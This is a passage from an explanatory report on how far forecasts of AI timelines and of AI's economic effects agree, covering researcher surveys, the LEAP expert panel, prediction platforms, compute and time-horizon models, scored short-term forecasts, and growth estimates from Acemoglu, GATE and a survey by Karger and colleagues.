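The IPCC, however, started making projections before it had good measurements. Its first report used an emissions scenario in 1990, two years after the panel's founding, when climate models were much simpler than they are now. It started early, so researchers have been able to check its projections against decades of observed temperatures. A panel on AI that waited until it could measure everything well would have no such record when governments came to rely on it.

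The UN panel's named topics for future briefs include the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of AI governance, and the use of AI in courts and financial markets. Projections are not among them, but the list is open. The members write that they are ready to take on new tasks from member states, so a government could ask them for a projected range for 2035.

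## How far do forecasts of AI timelines agree?

If a government asked the UN panel for a projected range for 2035, the panel would have plenty of published forecasts to assess, but those forecasts disagree by decades. In 2026, middle estimates for AI that can do nearly all office work ran from about 2028 to 2050 or later. The forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, from standing panels and prediction platforms, and from models that extend trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can complete. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but forecasters who use similar definitions still disagree widely.

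### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when AI will reach various levels of ability. In 2022 it contacted 4,271 researchers and 738 gave forecasts, according to Epoch AI's review of older forecasts. The response rate was 17 per cent, so the results could be skewed if people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to respond.

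The 2023 survey drew replies from thousands of researchers. Their median estimate was a 50 per cent chance that AI would do every task better than people by 2047, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an overview by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. The survey a year earlier, before ChatGPT came out, had put the date at 2060.

The researchers were far more cautious when asked about jobs, giving only a 20 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate every occupation by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps some respondents were thinking of work that people will always want a human to do, such as a priest's. 80,000 Hours also suspects that some didn't think carefully about the questions. A treasury that relied on the answer about tasks would prepare for the end of most wage income several decades sooner than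 one that relied on the answer about occupations.

Other answers are hard to reconcile too. The median researcher gave AI a 10 per cent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, but an even chance of being able to do every task only four years later. In 2022 the respondents expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Knowing how to build AI evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will advance, and few of these researchers had any practice at forecasting.

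### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to deal with some of these problems. It puts five or six questions to the same people about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years, so it can follow how individuals change their minds. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part:

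| Group | Experts |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry employees | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| AI policy researchers | 119 |

The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as those who have written highly cited papers, work at leading AI companies or do research at think tanks like Brookings and RAND. They also ask 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public the same questions.

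Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. Each question comes with background data and detailed rules for settling the answer later. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28 per cent of respondents but only 14 per cent of those invited. Employees of top AI laboratories made up 8 per cent of respondents, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics they measured had little effect, but weighting cannot correct for differences in outlook between respondents and non-respondents who share those characteristics.

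LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its unusually precise definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals, judged by their 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

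The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

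chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 per cent

The same sum gives 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s. That is close to 2060, the date Karnofsky gave in 2021 for transformative AI.

The panel expects AI to transform society sooner than it expects AGI. Panelists also rated AI on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where level 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity, level 9 a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and level 10 comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, which roughly matches the definition of transformative AI. The panelists apparently think AI could change the world as much as farming did while still doing some office work less well than professionals.

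LEAP can also separate disagreement among experts from the doubts that each expert has. For many questions, panelists give a range as well as a central estimate, and the organisers combine all the ranges into one distribution. Its variance, a measure of spread, has two parts:

total variance = average variance within experts' own forecasts + variance between experts' average forecasts

Across the first three rounds, disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's own forecast each made up about half of the total variance. For example, the median expert forecast that people will use generative AI in 18 per cent of American work hours in 2030. The combined distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and 53 per cent of its variance came from uncertainty within the experts' own forecasts. If all the experts settled on the same average but remained as uncertain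 as before, the standard deviation would fall only to 16 points (22 × √0.53). A consensus body that persuaded them all to agree on the average would therefore still have to publish a very wide range.

Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers on average, and differences between the groups were rarely statistically significant, so the disagreement is not mainly between professions.

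### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025, LEAP misreported the answer to one of its own questions. Its first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23 per cent, which Murphy and colleagues originally reported as a "23% chance" of rapid progress.

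Panelists can predict the same share of votes for a scenario while disagreeing about its probability. One might be sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", which means that "rapid" will lose. Another might see a 23 per cent chance that progress will be so fast that everybody chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23 per cent. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

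The organisers asked about votes because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", and they cannot reward accuracy without some way to settle the answer. The AGI question of 2026 also depends on the panel's opinion, but it asks for the chance that more than half will agree, so the answer is a probability. Still, it concerns the date when most panelists will accept that AGI exists, which could be later than the technology's arrival if experts are slow to admit that AI has met the definition.

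### Prediction platforms

The AGI question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record, has attracted nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. In 2020 the median had been 50 years away, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years later.

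Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which requires skill with robots. That could delay the date, because robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. But the definition doesn't require AI to work independently on long projects or have original scientific ideas, so a system might qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus users are also unusually interested in AI. Under the same definition, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AGI only a 25 per cent chance of arriving by about 2048. They made that forecast before ChatGPT led many people to bring their dates forward.

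Forecasting platforms have a good record on ordinary questions. A study of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, and they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This kind of evidence is a much stronger reason to trust a forecast of next year's benchmark scores than one for 2050.

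### Models of computing power

Both studies behind Karnofsky's figures of 80 and 20 per cent by 2100 used models, and they show how much a forecast depends on method.

The higher figure came from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using comparisons with nature that included the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime and all the computation in the evolution that produced the brain. The estimates ran from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra then projected how much training computation a developer could afford each year, based on the price of hardware, the efficiency of algorithms and the willingness to spend. The forecast date is the year when a developer can afford the required amount. After weighting the comparisons, Cotra got a median of 2052, and two years later moved to a personal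 median of 2040.

Tom Davidson's model, which gave the lower figure, starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed n times in a row and nothing else is known about it, then

chance of at least one success in the next k attempts = k ÷ (n + k + 1)

If each year since AI research began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of success in the next 16 years, by 2036, of 16 ÷ 81, or about 20 per cent. But the rule also implies an even chance of success in the first year, which is absurd for AI. Davidson therefore used lower starting chances, tried other ways to count attempts, and estimated an 11 per cent chance of success by 2050.

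Epoch AI compared these with three other models, whose medians ranged from 2064 to beyond 3000. The models based on detailed analysis of how someone might build AI gave earlier dates than those based on broad historical patterns. Judgement-based forecasts tended to be earlier still.

### Extending the length of tasks

More recent models often start from METR's time horizon. People with the right skills attempt each task first, and their average time on successful attempts becomes its length. An AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results:

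chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. If b were 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In November 2026, METR estimated that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. A working year is about 50 working weeks, so reaching year-long tasks would take between five and six more doublings. If that rate held, AI would complete such tasks by about the middle of 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take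 until early 2030.

Some of this projection's weaknesses are less serious than they look. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to test, which makes the estimates uncertain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's enlarged collection (2026) took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

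ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested what happens if the human task times are wrong. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation in the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. The doubling time matters more for forecasting, because when horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by only about four months.

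A harder problem is that each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling in length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easier range after March 2024, so part of the fast growth measured since then may reflect the choice of tasks.

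The trend may also end. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis that suggested a median of about three years to AGI, attributed the recent pace to a rapid shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending and could no longer expand so fast. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

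Finally, forecasters have to choose what length of task counts as the goal. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this required an 80 per cent success rate on three-year tasks, but changed the requirement to one-year tasks after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with new data, it moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

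### Forecasts for 2027 and forecasts for 2050

Kokotajlo and the others belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In November 2026 they brought their dates forward again, mainly because of a METR report about Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over all its human researchers. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

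Several methods gave similar dates. One extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments. Another extrapolated developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. The simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration.

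The group's main model had also failed to predict the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of one that large. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the superhuman researcher in those was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues say they have not established why the model was wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the remaining simulations.

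Other well-informed people expect longer timelines. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

| Forecaster | When | What AI must do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every task better than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Every occupation | 20% by 2079 |
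| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Meet four conditions, one involving robots | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Beat 90% of professionals at most non-physical work, at limited cost | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Differences in definition cannot explain the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. The project forecasts AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than LEAP's definition of AGI requires, yet it expects this AI much sooner. LEAP adds conditions about price, commercial release and the panel's agreement, but these would have to add more than a decade to reconcile the two forecasts. The LEAP survey also took place half a year earlier, before the METR report. Its experts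 may have shortened their timelines since then, although their average expectation on Silver's scale had risen by only 0.2 of a level between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

Comparing medians can exaggerate how much forecasters disagree. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would speed up its own development so much that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. A government that regards a 20 per cent chance of this as an emergency would have to prepare for it whether it believed Erdil or the AI Futures Project.

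### How the short-term forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but LEAP also asks its experts about events a year or two away, which can be checked sooner. In those forecasts, the experts have repeatedly underestimated how capable AI would become.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the problems in a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct solutions, but the median expert had still expected that level to take five years. The experts' median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was also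 too low by mid-2026.

Respondents to the spring 2026 survey predicted how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

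The experts' number implies that task length would double about every seven months, the long-run rate before 2024. At the 4.6-month rate in the UN panel's chart, the May figure would pass eight hours before the end of 2026. The median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Many panelists seem to have expected progress to slow to its earlier pace.

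LEAP's most striking miss was in mathematics. In August and September 2025 it asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

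AI solved one within a year of the survey. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, and that some 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

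Panelists who gave low figures had argued that such problems need deep new concepts, which AI of the current kind could not produce, and pointed to the slow record of human mathematicians. Many also noted that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, which they thought made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible regardless of AI's ability. That rule may excuse some of the low short-term figures, but not the forecast for 2040. The median expert saw a 40 per cent chance that AI would not succeed within 15 years, and it succeeded within one year.

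A single surprise should change how much weight each forecaster gets, though it does not prove any of them wrong, since events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. Suppose an official had trusted two panelists equally, one who gave the event a 10 per cent chance of happening by 2027 and one who gave it 50 per cent. Now that it has happened, the official should put five times as much weight on the second panelist as on the first, as far as this question goes.

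Some forecasters have instead expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. The best short-term forecast may therefore have been between those of LEAP's experts and *AI 2027*. Cotra made such a forecast in January 2026, predicting a 50 per cent time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. The working week in METR's November update is about 40 hours, at the top of that range, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

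### What these checks can show about 2040

LEAP's short-term errors are evidence that its experts underestimate how fast AI improves at tasks with checkable answers. A crude correction would move their AGI forecast from 2050 to around 2042, if AGI arrives this century. This supposes that all progress towards AGI has a doubling time of 4.6 months and that the experts assumed about seven, so the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to about 16. The corrected date is close to Erdil's median but still long after 2028.

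Even this correction may be unjustified, because the errors all concern programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to reward AI for success in training. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the work that AI learns last. A panelist could have badly underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics and still be right about 2050.

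METR's November update has some evidence about the slower kind of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that require judgement. In one of them, AI models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the tests considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover only one point in time, and a measured trend on such tasks would help AGI forecasters more than another mathematics score.

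The misses are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of unrelated misses would be. The same advances in training improved AI's programming, time horizon and mathematics, so a forecaster who failed to foresee those advances would get all the related questions wrong. A long series of questions on unrelated subjects, such as hiring, electricity use and drug sales, would test general skill better. LEAP asks such questions, but many will not be settled until 2030 or 2040.

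The panel's organisers plan to find out which panelists forecast the near future best and whether their long-run forecasts differ from those of the other panelists. This could give governments a reason to listen to some panelists more than others, but it would not prove that people who forecast accurately one year ahead can also do so 15 years ahead.

Accuracy on ordinary questions may also not carry over to the conditional questions that an IPCC-style body would have to answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers do not yet know how far that success extends to conditional ones. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one set of conditions occurs. If investment collapses in 2028, nobody will learn whether a projection that assumed steady growth was right.

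## Why do forecasts of AI's economic effects differ so widely?

Even if a finance ministry knew exactly when AGI would arrive, it would still not know how AGI would affect output, wages and tax revenue. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent (Shenk, 2026, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*). Some of the gap comes from forecasters measuring different things, and more comes from their assumptions about how much work AI will take over and whether it will speed up research. But in a large survey, economists who assumed the same AI capabilities still expected quite different economic effects (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*).

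### What the numbers measure

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel prize-winning economist at MIT. The OECD's estimates are several times higher. Two models in which AI takes over most or all work, one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the other Epoch AI's GATE, give results far above both.

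| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity, United States | Rises by an extra 0.07 percentage points a year for ten years |
| OECD | Labour productivity in countries such as the United States and Britain | Rises by an extra 0.4–1.3 points a year |
| Korinek and Suh | Total output, if AI can do all work within 20 years | Grows about 18% a year |
| GATE | World output, with the model's default settings | Grows 30% a year by 2035 |

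Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it also rises when workers get more equipment. Companies usually invest more when TFP improves, so the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply a gain in TFP by about 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity. That would raise Acemoglu's 0.07 points to about 0.1, still a quarter of the OECD's lowest figure.

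The two largest numbers are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them under "annual excess growth". Rich economies already grow by about 2 per cent a year, so Korinek and Suh's model adds about 16 percentage points to that. Their figure is also a projection, whereas Acemoglu's is closer to a forecast of the coming decade.

These differences explain at most a small part of the gap. Even if every forecast had measured labour productivity in the same country, the estimates would still range from about a tenth of a percentage point to well over ten.

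### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that links savings in one part of an economy to productivity in the whole. If a task makes up 5 per cent of the economy and becomes 10 per cent cheaper, overall productivity rises by about 0.5 per cent. To apply this to AI, Acemoglu needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will save there. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* breaks the calculation into four inputs:

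TFP gain = share of output from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

Out of every £100 of output, £20 comes from tasks that AI could do or help with. Within ten years, companies will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that £20, or £4.60. AI cuts the labour cost of an automated task by 27 per cent, but labour is only a little over half of the total cost, so the task becomes about 14 per cent cheaper. That saves about 66p on the £4.60, or 0.07 per cent of output a year over ten years.

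Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high. The experiments behind the 27 per cent used tasks that are easy to learn, where it is clear what a good result looks like. After allowing for harder tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, he puts the ten-year gain below 0.53 per cent.

Now suppose that AI can help with 60 per cent of the economy instead of 20, and leave everything else alone. The answer triples to 2.0 per cent over ten years, or 0.2 points a year. Aghion and Bunel chose that 60 per cent, and they also raised the other three inputs:

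0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 per cent

No input is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the result is ten times his because the differences multiply. Korinek and four colleagues used a similar formula in 2026 for a model that Anthropic published. In their modest scenario, TFP rises 0.7 per cent over six years, roughly what Acemoglu expects in ten. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, companies use it for 60 per cent of that work, and TFP rises 13.4 per cent, or 2.1 points a year. Similar formulas can therefore give 0.07 or 2.1 points a year, depending on the inputs.

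An economist who disagrees with one of these results has to dispute an input or object to something the formula leaves out. Acemoglu's first input is the easiest to dispute, because it comes from a 2023 study of what GPT-4-era AI could do, and AI can now complete some software tasks that take people a working week. The share of tasks worth automating is harder to update, because it depends on what companies would have to spend and reorganise, which AI test scores don't measure.

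The formula also omits new products, counting only savings on existing work. Economists at the International Monetary Fund who applied it to Europe looked only five years ahead, because it does not capture how a technology transforms an economy in the long run. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, objects most strongly to how Acemoglu treats research. It argues that even a modest change in how scientists work, with more discoveries made by computer, could double productivity growth, a possibility Acemoglu sets aside.

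### How growth could explode

People are the scarce ingredient in today's economy. A factory that doubles its machines but not its staff gets less than twice the output, because nobody is free to run some of the machines. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, explain that this limit disappears if machines can also do the workers' jobs. Doubling the machines then doubles the output, and the owners can spend the proceeds on still more machines. In a simple textbook version,

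growth = share of output invested × yearly output per £1 of machines − share of machines that wear out

Suppose that an economy invests 30 per cent of its output, each £100 of machines produces £50 of goods a year, and 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year. Even without new ideas, the economy grows by 10 per cent a year (0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05).

If AI can also do research, a second loop starts. AI finds ways to improve chips, robots and AI itself, and the improved AI finds more. Once these improvements have doubled what each machine produces, growth in the example reaches 25 per cent (0.30 × 1.00 − 0.05). The richer economy can run more AI researchers, so the next doubling may take less time. Growth keeps speeding up, which economists call explosive growth, unless new ideas become harder to find faster than the research effort grows. In a 2024 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay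 Besiroglu gave explosive growth about even odds by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed.

High growth might not bring high tax revenue under current rules. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone still has a job, but wages fall by about 85 per cent once machines can do the same work cheaply. A government that relies on taxing wages would then need another source of revenue, even though the economy would be growing faster than ever before.

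The GATE model links investment and automation in a similar way. Money buys computing power, which automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. GATE assumes a planner who always invests the amount that is best for households in the long run, which for 2025 was about $25 trillion. Five of the biggest American technology companies invested $448 billion that year, less than a fiftieth as much. Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't expect American growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years, and the model was designed for qualitative insights. Reading its output as a forecast is a mistake, though lists of forecasts often include it.

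### The objection from bottlenecks

Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they still consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things all have to happen:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes.
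- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second condition is less obvious than the others. Suppose a product takes one hour of office work and one hour of work that only a person can do. If AI makes the office work instant, each product takes one hour instead of two, and output doubles. Better AI can't raise output any further, because each product still takes an hour of human work. The same happens across an economy when software gets cheaper and people spend the savings on nursing, live music or land, which stay scarce.

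Growth of 4.7 per cent a year is enough to double output in 15 years, and growth of 16.6 per cent would make people ten times as rich. Moll and Imas suggest that people who predict such high rates would often choose lower ones if they first considered how rich everyone would be at the end. They call 4 to 5 per cent a reasonable baseline, though not a forecast, and have bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

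Bottlenecks are a strong argument against explosive growth by 2035 and a weaker one against explosive growth by 2100. A task that still needs a person limits output only while nobody can build a robot that does it, or while customers insist on a person. In the models with explosive growth, machines eventually do nearly everything, so the argument is mostly about how long the last tasks take to automate. Moll and Imas say they make no claim about 2080.

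Current data cannot settle the disagreement. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on American productivity still appeared small. They thought the recent pickup in productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. But most companies used AI very little or not at all, so an optimist would also have expected a small effect at this stage.

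### The survey by Karger and colleagues

Most published estimates combine a view of what AI will be able to do with a view of how the economy will respond. Karger and colleagues asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. It covered the US economy in 2030 and 2050, and described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

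- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

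In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do but don't specify how much people use it.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. They also made forecasts for each scenario and an overall forecast that accounted for all the possibilities. The median overall forecast for growth in the years up to 2030 was about 2.5 per cent in every group. That is somewhat above most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2 per cent, but not dramatically so. The economists expected the same rate in the late 2040s.

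| Economists' median forecasts | Latest figure | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Most of the rest comes from trends such as ageing. The changes are large but have precedents. The American economy grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1951 and 1973, and the richest tenth held 80 per cent of the wealth in the late 1930s. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, superforecasters expected growth of 4.0 per cent, the public 4.5 and the AI experts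 5.3. No group's median was close to 18 or 30 per cent.

These medians come with a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 per cent range for growth in the late 2040s ran from 1 to 7 per cent. Growth of 1 per cent would be slower than today's, even though AI would outperform people at most things.

The economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth from such powerful AI was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity and personal computers, for example, took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that several respondents doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts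 often expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs, which are part of the feedback loop that drives growth in the explosive-growth models.

The survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it. An explosion in growth is the kind of event that past data would not show. But the economists' views on growth don't seem to depend much on how optimistic they are about AI. The LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice the median in the main study. Yet the LEAP economists' median forecast for growth up to 2030 in that scenario was 3.0 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent in the main study.

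### Separating views on AI from views on the economy

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect different AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues separated these with the law of total variance, the rule behind LEAP's split between disagreement and personal uncertainty. Here it divides the variance, or average squared distance from the mean, by scenario:

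total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

Two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give rapid AI a 50 per cent chance and expect growth of 2 per cent without it. With rapid AI, Ana expects 4 per cent and Ben expects 8. The four conditional forecasts are 2, 2, 4 and 8, with a mean of 4 and a variance of (4 + 4 + 0 + 16) ÷ 4 = 6.

Without rapid AI, the forecasts agree, so the variance is 0. With rapid AI, they are each 2 points from their average of 6, so the variance is 4. The average variance within scenarios is therefore 2. The scenario averages, 2 and 6, are each 2 points from the overall mean, so the variance between scenarios is 4. The two parts add up to the total variance of 6.

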